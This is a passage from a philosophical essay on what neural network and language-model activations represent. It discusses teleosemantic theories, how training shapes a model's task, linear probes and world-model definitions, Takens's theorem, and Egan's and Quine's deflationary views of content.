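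R(a, b) ⇔ T(f(a), f(b)) ⇔ S(g(f(a)), g(f(b))),

so the activations correspond to the cities as well. This would be true even if the network used only the match with the text.

Williams notes that a network may match a structure S only because S matches a further structure, S*, and that the match with S* may more directly explain what the network does. Abdou and colleagues (2021), for instance, found a modest match between how three language models arrange colour terms and how similar the colours look. The models may be using only the statistics of words like "turquoise" and "navy", which themselves match how similar the colours look.

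Shea tries to deal with such cases by requiring that a correspondence explain success directly, so the most accurate match does not always determine what is represented. He imagines a rat whose internal map matches differences in light across a room more accurately than it matches distances. The map would still represent distances, because they directly explain how the rat finds short routes, while the light is relevant only because it varies with location.

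What directly explains a language model's success depends on what the model is supposed to do. If its task is to predict words, patterns in text explain its success directly, and facts about cities matter only because they influence what people write. The facts explain its success directly if its task is to answer questions about cities.

### The same answer as a success and a failure

Williams uses an example to show that whether a model's answer is correct depends on which task we take it to have. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that hasn't been retrained also keeps answering "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still correct if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

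Before the move, "Warsaw" was correct under both descriptions of the task, so researchers cannot tell from the model's good record up to then which task it was performing. They could stipulate a task, which Williams says the philosopher Jacqueline Harding is content to do. But two researchers who stipulated different tasks could reach different conclusions about what the same activations represent. Williams looks instead for a fact about the model that makes some outcomes successes and others failures.

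### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have looked to the history of living things for a fact that fixes what an internal state represents. Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological function, and their standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the simplified version that philosophers discuss, a cell in the frog's eye fires when such a thing passes and directs the tongue towards it. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on a wire. The cell's firing could represent a pattern of light on the retina, a small dark thing, a fly or food.

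On Shea's account, an outcome counts as a success if producing such outcomes in the past helped create or maintain the system's present disposition to produce them. He calls this stabilisation and describes three ways it can happen. Natural selection spreads the disposition through a population, feedback strengthens it in an individual that learns, or the behaviour keeps an organism alive to repeat it. The system must also be able to reach the outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. A function can also come from deliberate design.

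Frogs are disposed to snap because their ancestors caught food that way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if every small dark thing in the frogs' past had been a fly, we could not use natural selection to determine whether frogs represent flies or small dark things. Shea replies, much as Millikan does, that selection is a causal process. Flies kept frogs alive because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark, so the two properties do not explain the frogs' survival equally well, even if they were perfectly correlated.

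Millikan holds that the frog's state represents the condition that explains how the behaviour it prompts led to survival and reproduction. Shea groups the philosopher Fred Dretske with Millikan, because Dretske also ties content to whatever explains successful behaviour. On such a view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Karen Neander disagrees, arguing that content concerns the properties an animal responds to and can tell apart. She sees no error when a frog snaps at a pellet, because nothing in the frog has broken down. She also points out that scientists who study how toads catch prey want to know how a toad recognises prey.

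Shea answers that a state can be in error without any internal fault, because the surroundings may differ from those in which the disposition developed. If a toad moved to a place full of small dark things that are not flies, then on Neander's account it would represent them all correctly and still go hungry. Its representations would not help explain its failure. Shea adds that we may want to know how an animal recognises what it represents, but that this question makes sense only if the cues it uses can differ from what it represents.

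The disagreement matters for language models. A model trained only on text can respond only to text, so Neander's approach would favour saying that it represents text. Millikan's approach allows the model to represent things it has never had contact with, if those things explain its success.

Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimus tests how far to accept Millikan's view. Kimus are attracted to the red of the sun, so they climb hills at dusk, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has ever encountered a snorf. Pietroski finds it obvious that kimus represent redness, but if content depends on what explains success, they represent the direction where there are no snorfs. Shea accepts the second answer for creatures as simple as those in his case studies. He gives little weight to intuitions about such creatures, and suspects that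 people who find the result absurd are imagining kimus with conscious experiences of red.

### What training rewards

Training a neural network is also a process of stabilisation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that training meets the teleosemantic requirement that representations emerge from something like selection. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), imagine a bank whose network outputs credit scores, and note that the same initial program could have learned to judge people's politics or favourite films if its programmers had used other training data. The meaning of the network's output therefore seems to depend partly on its training.

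Most language models are first trained to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. If a false statement is the most common continuation, this training makes the model more likely to produce it. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text, so answering "Warsaw" would still count as a success if Poland moved its capital.

Many models are then trained further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, perhaps for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. A separate network learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Williams argues that raters mark down false answers because they are false, so truth has helped to shape the model. A model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, and "Warsaw" becomes an error when the capital moves. Williams notes that Dimitri Coelho Mollo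 and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They too argue that the two kinds of feedback give models different tasks, although they mainly discuss the information that internal states carry, rather than structure.

The contrast is smaller than this suggests, because raters can reward only what they believe is true. The table shows how further training would affect each answer after the move.

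| Answer | Pretraining on text that still names Warsaw | Ratings from people who know about the move | Ratings from people who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | Strengthens it | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| "Kraków" | Weakens it | Strengthens it | Weakens it |

Raters who haven't heard the news reward the same answer as pretraining. The facts also influence pretraining, since people mostly wrote that Warsaw was the capital because it was. In both cases truth affects the model only through people. Williams is right that ratings differ from pretraining, because raters respond to what an answer means, while the error in pretraining depends only on which token came next. But this shows only that ratings give the model a task that concerns meaning, which could be to say what is true or to say what raters believe.

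The reply to Fodor is that flies fed frogs because they were nutritious, whatever they looked like. The same reasoning makes the problem worse for a model trained on ratings. An answer earns a high rating because the rater believes it, and its truth matters only if it affects that belief, so the model's task would be to say what raters believe. Williams's best response may be to appeal to design, since companies collect ratings partly because they want true answers.

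The same conflict arises for the imaginary credit program. The bank says a score of 550 measures how creditworthy the applicant is. But the programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, so training rewarded it for copying even the assessors' mistakes. The bank's purpose suggests that the output represents creditworthiness, while the training signal suggests that it represents the score an assessor would have given.

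### Steps inside the network

The task of a whole network does not determine what each step inside it represents. Williams describes two ways a pretrained model might predict what people write about capitals. It might rely directly on statistics that link names such as "Poland" and "Warsaw". Or it might first work out the actual capital and then adjust the answer to the context, for example by making it less accurate if the writer seems to know little geography. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise accept that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, and ask whether models come to represent the world as a means of predicting text.

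If a model works in the second way, it exploits two correspondences in sequence. Activations in earlier layers match the actual capitals, and activations in later layers match what a particular writer is likely to say. Whether the model represents the world or text then depends on which activations we ask about. Shea expects this in systems with several stages. The human visual system, for example, represents an object's size, shape and velocity on the way to recognising it as a fly.

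If the earlier activations led straight to word probabilities, their match with text would be enough to explain the model's success, and their match with actual capitals could be a by-product. But a later step that adjusts the answer to suit the writer needs a starting point that does not already depend on who is writing. The actual capital can serve as that starting point, although an average of what people write might do almost as well where most people are right.

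Knowing how a model was trained is therefore not enough to choose between these mechanisms. Williams proposes experiments that adjust the match with the world and the match with text separately. Chen and colleagues (2023) intervened on models' internal geography, but altered only the match with the world. Williams adds that researchers should measure the effect by the standard the model was trained to meet. If a model has only been pretrained, an adjustment helps if it makes the model better at predicting text, even where the text is false.

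### Identical systems with different histories

A network's history can determine which of two domains with the same structure it represents. If content depends on history and design, a network trained on the imaginary country's ten digit-shaped letters can represent letters, while our identical network represents numerals. But then physically identical networks can differ in what they represent, and nobody could discover the difference by examining the networks alone.

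Critics of teleosemantic theories press this point with the thought experiment of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy walks and talks like anyone else, but it has no history of selection or learning, so these theories imply that at first none of its internal states represents anything.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She argues that human beings form a historical kind, united by descent, and that we can't draw conclusions about something outside that kind from what we know about people. Shea finds this incomplete. If Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall as a person does, because gravity depends only on his present properties, and Millikan has to explain why content is different. David Papineau replies that science and philosophy have discovered that content, as it exists in our world, is historical. We might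 classify things differently if swamp creatures were common, but there are none.

Shea argues instead that a system without a history has no successes or failures for representations to explain. He imagines two machines that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably reaches a little too far to the outside, so that objects glance off its hand. If an accident rewires Catcher to behave like Misser, it may now be failing to catch things or succeeding at letting them glance off, and nothing about its present workings determines which. If Catcher had already learned from catching things, or survived by doing so, it would now be failing.

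His theory does not cover conscious states or ordinary beliefs, so it does not imply that Swampman has no thoughts. The history it requires can also be very short, because a swamp animal would start to acquire functions as soon as it began to learn from what it did.

This last reply works less well for neural networks, since many have fixed weights once training ends. If a random process happened to produce the weights of a trained language model, the resulting model would not learn from use. It would acquire a function only when someone adopted it for a purpose. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its weights come from the original's training.

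One could avoid the problem by defining success without reference to the past. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define it by the capacity that a mechanism supports, such as finding one's way, and a physical duplicate in the same surroundings would have the same capacities. But a language model can both predict what people write and name most capitals correctly. If Poland's capital moved, the answer "Warsaw" would be a success for one capacity and a failure for the other, and the mechanism alone doesn't determine which capacity defines success.

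### Targets that training cannot separate

Varied enough training can often distinguish between candidates. Shea discusses a system many animals have for comparing quantities. More objects usually cover a larger area, so in a narrow range of cases the system could be tracking either number or area. But experimenters can reward an animal for choosing the more numerous group across many kinds of objects, and number then explains its success better than area does.

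More varied cases cannot settle which of two candidates is represented if the two occur together in every possible case and explain success equally well. Shea admits that even the frog's state is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". He does not think this is a fault in the theory, because he sees no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish them.

A disc's colour and its owner go together in this way in every game of Othello. The reply to Fodor depended on the fact that being nutritious helped the frog, while being small and dark did not. But describing the discs by colour or by owner explains equally well why a move is legal.

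The way the network currently works may still support one interpretation over the other. Its later layers might combine each disc's colour with whose turn it is, or they might respond directly to whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Both arrangements would produce the same legal moves, but the network would be sensitive to different relations among its activations in each case.

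## The view that a simple readout fixes what is represented

Most researchers who study the insides of networks use the working criterion that a network represents a property if a simple function can read that property from its activations. They seldom use training history to decide what an activation represents. The function is usually linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, perhaps with a constant. This criterion can distinguish between some descriptions of what is represented that explain a network's success equally well. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear probe reads "mine" and "theirs" more accurately than "black" and "white", although either description explains why a move is legal.

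The idea is often called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A linear probe's weights define such a direction, and the probe's output measures how far an activation lies along that direction. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

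They also argue that the hypothesis is too loose to test unless researchers specify a model, a layer, a property and a set of inputs. In two language models, for example, the step from a country to its capital is close to linear, but the step from a company to its chief executive is not. Some models place the days of the week around a circle, so no single direction puts them in order.

### Why the readout has to be simple

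If any function could count as a readout, "cat" could be read from the retina, because the signals leaving it contain enough information for the rest of the brain to identify a cat. Yet nobody thinks that the retina recognises cats. Neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing artificial neural networks*. The same problem arises in artificial networks, because each layer gets its information from the one before. If some function can read a property from layer 6, another can read it from layer 1 by first computing what the layers in between compute, so a probe without limits could never show that layer 6 had computed anything.

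Restricting the probe to weighted sums avoids this. The restriction is reasonable because units also start from weighted sums, so if a linear probe can read a property, a single unit in the next layer could read it too. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes the same argument for neurons in the brain. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) suggests that this may be why networks learn linear representations, since multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights lets each unit pick out different properties. The paper leaves a full explanation to future work.

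### A definition of a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns the criterion into a definition. One example is the network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. A single unit out of 4,096 turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative.

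| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world that produces the data | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α | The process that turns the world into data | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | The data | The text of the reviews |
| f₁ | The part of the network that computes Z from X | The earlier calculations |
| Z | The activations | The values of the units |
| f₂ | The part of the network that computes Y from Z | The final calculations |
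| Y | The output | A prediction of the next character |
| M | The proposed world model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | The direct route from W to M | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | The readout from Z to M | Looking up the value of one unit |

There are two routes from the world to the model. One goes through the network: the world produces data, the network computes activations from the data, and g reads the model from the activations. The other applies φ₁ directly to the world. The activations contain the model M if both routes lead to the same place, so that for every state w of the world

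g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w).

In practice, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation. When Radford and colleagues tested their unit on film reviews, a cut-off on its value correctly sorted 92.30 per cent of them into positive and negative. A linear classifier that used all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88 per cent.

The equation alone is trivial, because we could pick any g and define φ₁ as the whole route through the network, and the two routes would always agree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. For g, the class might contain all linear functions or, as in the example, only functions that read a single unit. Choosing a class for φ₁ is harder because nobody can describe reviewers and their feelings mathematically. The three suggest functions that a person can understand,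 but admit that this is somewhat vague.

### Models that come free with the data

Sometimes a readout succeeds because the input already contained the world model in a simple form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no simple function computes it directly from the input X. That is, no function h in the class corresponding to the permitted readouts satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x.

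This condition excludes some impressive results. Suppose a network's input for each word is a list of how often that word occurs with every other word. These counts already contain rough directions for gender and for the relation between countries and their capitals. If the network's activations also contain such directions, the network may only have passed them on from its input.

Without some limit on the number of dimensions, the condition would exclude almost nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 words, each with a list of 10,000 counts. Unless some lists are weighted sums of others, a linear function can assign any value we choose to each word, such as the number of letters in its Welsh translation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the directions for gender and capitals are more interesting because they remain when one keeps only the few dimensions along which the counts vary most.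 The same problem arises with probes. In a network with 512 activations, a linear probe with a constant can usually fit any labels for 513 inputs, so researchers need many more inputs than that.

A less obvious case comes from a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981. It concerns systems that change by a fixed rule while an observer measures only one quantity. Take a weight that bounces on a spring. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, but the observer records only the position x, at regular intervals. If ω is 2π divided by the number of measurements per bounce, the velocity at time t is

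vₜ = ω(xₜ cos ω − xₜ₋₁) / sin ω.

The velocity never appears in the data, but it is a weighted sum of the last two measurements. With twelve measurements per bounce, it is about 0.91xₜ − 1.05xₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the latest measurement and xₜ₋₁ the one before it. A linear probe could therefore find the velocity in any network that merely kept those two measurements.

Takens proved something similar for a very wide range of systems. If the state has n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity, treated as the coordinates of a point, trace out a copy of the system's behaviour in all n dimensions. The copy may be bent or stretched, but it isn't torn, and different states stay distinct. The quantity has to be a suitable one, but *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that the suitable quantities form an open and dense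 set. Roughly, if a quantity doesn't work, an arbitrarily small change to it gives one that does.

A network that predicts the next measurement may contain a faithful copy of the whole system just because it keeps a window of recent inputs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found something close to this when they trained one-layer transformers on partial measurements of non-linear systems. Attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, reconstructed the hidden state from past measurements much as Takens's theorem describes.

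Such a discovery can be nontrivial despite Takens's theorem, because recent measurements may encode the system's state nonlinearly. In a system more complicated than a spring, for example, the velocity may be a nonlinear function of those measurements. If a linear probe can read the velocity from a network's activations but not from the measurements, the network has computed at least part of that function.

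Whether a feature counts as learned also depends on how we describe the data. We can't tell from any single character whether a review is positive, so if a readout may use only one number, the sentiment unit counts as learned. But Radford and colleagues report that an earlier classifier based on short phrases sorted 91.87 per cent of the film reviews correctly, almost as many as their unit. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using the 500,000 most common words and phrases was 95.64 per cent accurate, compared with 95.22 per cent for one using the whole network. If we describe the reviews as lists of words and phrases instead of characters, a simple readout can identify their sentiment without the network.

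### Emergent and causal models

A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the output Y. If Radford and colleagues had trained their network to report sentiment, finding sentiment in the layer before the output would be unsurprising. Similarly, Othello-GPT's output gives a probability for each move, and a cut-off on those probabilities picks out the legal ones, so a model of the legal moves would not be emergent.

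These conditions determine whether a discovery is interesting, but not what the activations represent. The last layer of Othello-GPT may well represent the legal moves, even if that is unsurprising. We can't use the "emergent" condition to argue that it represents the board instead.

The causal condition is more relevant to content, because it requires the later part of the network to depend on M. In the strictest version, M determines the entire output, so there is a function φ₂ such that φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z) for all activations z. The sentiment unit fails this test, since nobody can predict the next character from a reviewer's mood alone. A weaker version requires M to determine one aspect of the output:

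φ₂(g(z)) = A(f₂(z)),

where A(y) is the chosen aspect of the output y. For the sentiment unit, A is how positive the generated text sounds to a person. Radford and colleagues held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" and at −1 it produced complaints, although some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences.

### Several models at once

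More than one M can satisfy the definition, which matters if a simple readout is supposed to settle what a network represents. It doesn't undermine Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's goal, which was to give experimenters a common language.

It is often harmless for a network to match several things at once. If a readout g is linear, so is −g, so a unit for how positive a review is can equally be a unit for how negative it is. A network can also represent different things in different directions. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations linearly encode both whose discs are whose and which discs the last move flipped, and there is no reason to choose between these. There may be very many such properties, since according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that linear functions can recover may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

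One readout can fit rival descriptions of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg interpret the sentiment unit as a model of the writer's state of mind, but it could also be a model of the text's tone. In their account, the direct route from world to model is the judgement of human labellers, who have to work out the writer's mood from the text. Mood and tone would differ in a review by someone paid to praise a product they dislike, and a network that receives only text would presumably follow the tone. Radford and colleagues' intervention doesn't favour the state-of-mind interpretation either, because it changed the tone of reviews that had no human writer. Requiring a simpler g cannot decide between the two interpretations, since both use the same g and differ only in φ₁.

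Researchers can rule out some rival interpretations by choosing inputs carefully. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A direction for bridges in general or for famous landmarks would also respond to these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest responses. This kind of check works when some inputs fit one interpretation but not another, provided that someone has thought of both.

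People may not think of the right functions to test. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, mention neurons that researchers describe as responsive to faces but that respond more strongly to certain computer-generated images than to natural images of faces. If φ₁ has to be a function that people can describe easily, "face" will pass the test and a more accurate description may not.

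### A distance or its square

Nanda and colleagues imagine a network with a perfect model of the physical world. To compute the gravitational force between two objects, it uses a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron could be a non-linear representation of the distance or a linear representation of the distance squared, so whether the representation counts as linear depends on which quantity we choose. The square is a natural quantity for this calculation because gravitational force is inversely proportional to it. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

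We can see what a linear probe would find by trying three distances.

| Distance r | Neuron's value | Best linear estimate of r | Best linear estimate of r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.84 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.06 | 9 |

The probe recovers r² exactly, but it also accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in r. A researcher who tested only r could easily report that the network represents distance linearly.

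Since distances are never negative, r and r² can each be calculated from the other, and both concern the same two objects. The example is therefore more of a problem for the claim that a representation is linear than for the claim that it is about distance. It does show that we cannot use a linear readout to choose which quantities to test.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use mathematics to narrow down which readouts count as simple. They start from the fact that one can rotate, stretch or shift a network's final activations without changing any output, by adjusting the last set of weights to compensate. A good class of probes should be able to read the same properties before and after such a change. They prove that if a class meets this condition, a fixed, finite number of weights specifies each probe in it, and adding or scaling its probes always gives another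 probe in the class, then the class must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear functions with a constant are the case of degree 1.

This is a real restriction, but it doesn't favour degree 1 over degree 2, which also allows squares and products of activations. If a neuron held r itself, a linear probe would read r exactly but not r², while a quadratic probe would read both exactly. Quadratic probes can also find things that linear ones miss. On a task about agreement between different tokens, Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes.

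The argument also applies only to the final layer. In the middle layers of a network, many units apply a non-linear function to each activation separately, so rotating the activations would change what the network computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this makes individual neurons special in such layers, which gives some support to reading sentiment from a single unit.

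Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues call linearity "a fairly arbitrary threshold" for what a downstream neuron could read and would rather treat simplicity as a matter of degree. One could measure a readout's simplicity by its number of parameters, the length of its shortest description or the number of examples needed to train it. But these measures can give different results. A linear readout that uses three of 500 activations has as many parameters as one that uses them all, but a shorter description.

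### Simplicity for the network itself

A defender can reply that what counts as simple depends on the network, not on what people find natural. If the next step in the calculation divides by the neuron's value, then r² is the quantity that step uses. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a rule that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the activations. In the last layer of a typical language model, that component is linear apart from a final conversion to probabilities, so the rule implies a linear probe there and a different kind elsewhere.

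In a transformer, for example, attention heads determine how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. For the activations rᵢ and rⱼ of two words, a head computes the score (Krᵢ)·(Qrⱼ), where K and Q are matrices of weights. This score is not linear, because it multiplies activations by each other. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes of this form to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They estimated that an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about this structure, and their probe extracted 28.0 of them from the language model BERT. Probes that forced K and Q to be equal, as some earlier ones in effect did, extracted only 23. The probe couldn't extract most of the structure from an untrained network of the same design, so training had made it available.

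Giving a probe the same form as one of the network's own components answers the objection that the choice of readout is arbitrary. But such a probe shows only what the component could read with suitable weights. When Pimentel and colleagues looked at BERT's own attention heads, with the weights BERT had learned, none produced scores that closely resembled the grammatical structure. Several heads may each use part of that structure, or BERT may not use it for this purpose at all.

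We could tighten the rule to count only the readout that the component's actual weights perform. The answer would then be a fact about the network, but the criterion would become a version of the requirement that processing be sensitive to the relation in question. Simplicity would add little, since a complicated readout would count just as much if the network performed it.

A network may also have several readers. Suppose that another part of the imagined network computes travel times, which are proportional to r. That part has to take a square root before it can use the neuron's value, while the part that computes gravity can use the value directly. And if we count all later processing as part of the readout, the retina represents cats. As Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability*, a decoder that can identify objects from retinal signals certainly exists, in the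 brain of the person whose retina it is. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the view has to limit how many steps a readout may take, and the network doesn't supply that limit.

One option is to define representation relative to a readout. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines an internal state h as representing s when s = π(h), where π is a chosen readout. A neuron with the value 9 then represents a squared distance of 9 if π is the identity, and a distance of 3 if π takes the square root.

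Even a single, fixed readout would not determine whether the sentiment unit represents the writer's feelings or the tone of the text. The network receives only the text, so if an honest reviewer and a paid one write the same words, all its units take the same values and it makes the same predictions.

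## The view that there is no single right answer

Structure, training history and simple readouts each rule out some candidate targets, but the sentiment unit could still represent either the reviewer's mood or the tone of the review. Some philosophers think we should stop looking for a further fact that decides between such candidates. Egan gives perhaps the best reason in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. Neuroscientists routinely describe brain states as representations, although philosophers have never agreed on a relation that gives a state its content. Neuroscientists are unlikely to have found one that philosophers missed, so their work does not seem to need such a relation. Adding conditions to the existing theories may not help either, because if a relation has to be very complicated to give the right answers, we will wonder why it should determine content.

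People who accept that there is no single right answer can still disagree about what content is. Egan thinks theorists add descriptions of content to suit their purposes, and that the scientific explanation works without them. Willard Van Orman Quine's work on translation suggests that an interpretation is right if it fits all the facts, and that conflicting interpretations may fit them equally well. Others hold that states have content regardless of our purposes, but that this content is less specific than our words, or that one state has several contents at once.

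### Content as a gloss

Egan's simplest example in *How to Think about Mental Content* is an adding machine. A machine adds if we can map its physical states to numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. Describing the machine this way already means treating its states as representing numbers. Egan calls this mathematical content.

When a person reaches for a cup, the brain may subtract the hand's position from the cup's. If the hand is at (3, 1) and the cup at (5, 4), the difference is (2, 3). Egan points out that a sailor can use the same calculation to find the course to buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port. The subtraction itself does not determine whether it is about cups or treasure.

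In Egan's view, the scientific theory consists of the mathematical function, the steps and structures that compute it, and facts about the surroundings that explain why computing it is useful. For example, a filter in the visual system calculates how quickly light intensity changes across the retinal image. Where sharp changes occur at several scales at once, there is usually a physical boundary in the scene. These facts explain how the filter helps an animal see. Egan calls the added description that a state "represents an edge" a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain and makes the process easier to follow.

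Egan imagines the same visual mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently and the mechanism's states correlate with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows helps the creatures there see. A publisher who wants one textbook for both planets has the author write that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The book sells badly on Earth because readers there want to know how they see edges. "Edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge" but less useful to them.

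A theorist still cannot choose just any content. Egan says that to interpret a state as representing a stock index, we would need evidence that it tracks the index. The system must also use the state in a way that contributes to the ability being explained. Within those limits, a biologist might say that a frog's internal state represents flies when explaining the frog's place in its habitat, and small dark moving things when explaining how its eyes work.

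Whether a response counts as an error also depends on what we are explaining. In poor light, the visual filter may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It has still computed its usual function correctly. Egan holds that we can call the result a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

### How much of the theory is a gloss?

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) drew the objection that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the theory cannot be separated from the gloss. Egan replied that scientists can describe an ability in terms of content and still explain it without appealing to content.

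Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find it awkward to be a realist about vehicles while holding that their content depends on our purposes. The problem is easy to see in artificial networks, where researchers do not agree on what the vehicles are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space or part of a circuit, and attributes this to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. If the choice of level depends on what someone wants to explain, then what counts as a vehicle also depends on it.

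Mathematical content may not be determinate either, as *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues. Suppose each state of the adding machine that stood for n now stands for 2ⁿ. Under the old reading, the states for 2 and 3 together cause the state for 5. Under the new one, those same states stand for 4 and 8 and cause the state for 32, so the machine multiplies, although nothing inside it has changed. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, adds that if we identify a computation partly by what its states are about in the world, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

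If these objections succeed, more of the theory depends on our purposes, and content is no more determinate than before. Egan already accepts some of this dependence, since she thinks even mathematical content reflects a practical preference for functions we understand well. The causal organisation would remain, and it is the same whether we call the machine an adder or a multiplier.

Defenders of content challenge Egan more directly. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen accepts mathematical content but denies that cognitive content is only a gloss. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for including content in a scientific theory. Scientists must use the content to classify states, and it must have a natural basis. Heemskerk argues that in certain studies the content meets both conditions.

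### Quine's argument about translation

Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", "stage in the life of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". According to *Concept Alignment* (2024), Quine held that infinitely many such translations fit any behaviour the linguist might observe. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same". A linguist who translates it as "part of the same rabbit" can still take "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part".

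We can make similar adjustments when we interpret a network. Suppose the distances between a language model's activations correspond to the distances between cities. We could say that the activations represent the cities. We could also say that they represent town halls, and that the distance between two activations corresponds to the distance between the cities those town halls serve. Both interpretations fit the network equally well. Quine's argument also applies to the words in the training text, so we can't settle the question by saying that its writers meant cities.

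Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour. Radical interpretation is the general problem of working out what a system believes and desires from the physical facts about it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the problem to neural networks, where the facts include weights, activations and history as well as inputs and outputs. These extra facts rule out many rival interpretations. For example, one network might look up its answers while another calculates the same answers, and their activations could show which is which. But the activations cannot rule out the town-hall interpretation, because the network computes the same thing under either interpretation.

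Egan thinks ordinary language settles such cases. We have a common word for flies and none for stages of flies, so scientists talk about flies. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, rejects the theory behind Quine's argument, which says that a concept gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it to other concepts. On that theory, we can change what one concept means and compensate by changing others. Natural selection makes no inferences, so if selection determines content, there is nothing to reinterpret in this way. Millikan also warns that indeterminate evidence about history does not make the history itself indeterminate.

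This is a good reason to doubt that indeterminacy about one state spreads to all the others, but it does less to settle the original examples. As Egan notes, a detector of undetached fly parts would have helped frogs feed just as well as a detector of flies.

### Coarse and multiple contents

Millikan accepts that some content is indeterminate but thinks the problem is usually confined to particular states. Evolution might favour a sense organ that carries two slightly different kinds of information for two purposes, which would make its content equivocal. Content can also be vague, because there may be no principled way to say whether a fly, food or certain proteins explain why a frog survived. A system can also become confused in unusual conditions. Someone looking through a stereoscope receives a different picture in each eye but sees one object, and Millikan says the experience is equivocal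 between the two pictures.

On Millikan's account, a language model might have equivocal states too. If pretraining and later training on human ratings shape the same activation but favour slightly different contents, the activation's history may not necessarily give either content priority.

Shea holds that the frog's state is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and also between true flies and other flying invertebrates. He says the state might have each of these contents, in which case we could use any of them to explain the frog's behaviour, or it might have a single content for which our language has no exact word. He does not choose between these possibilities, and uses "flyish" as a loose label.

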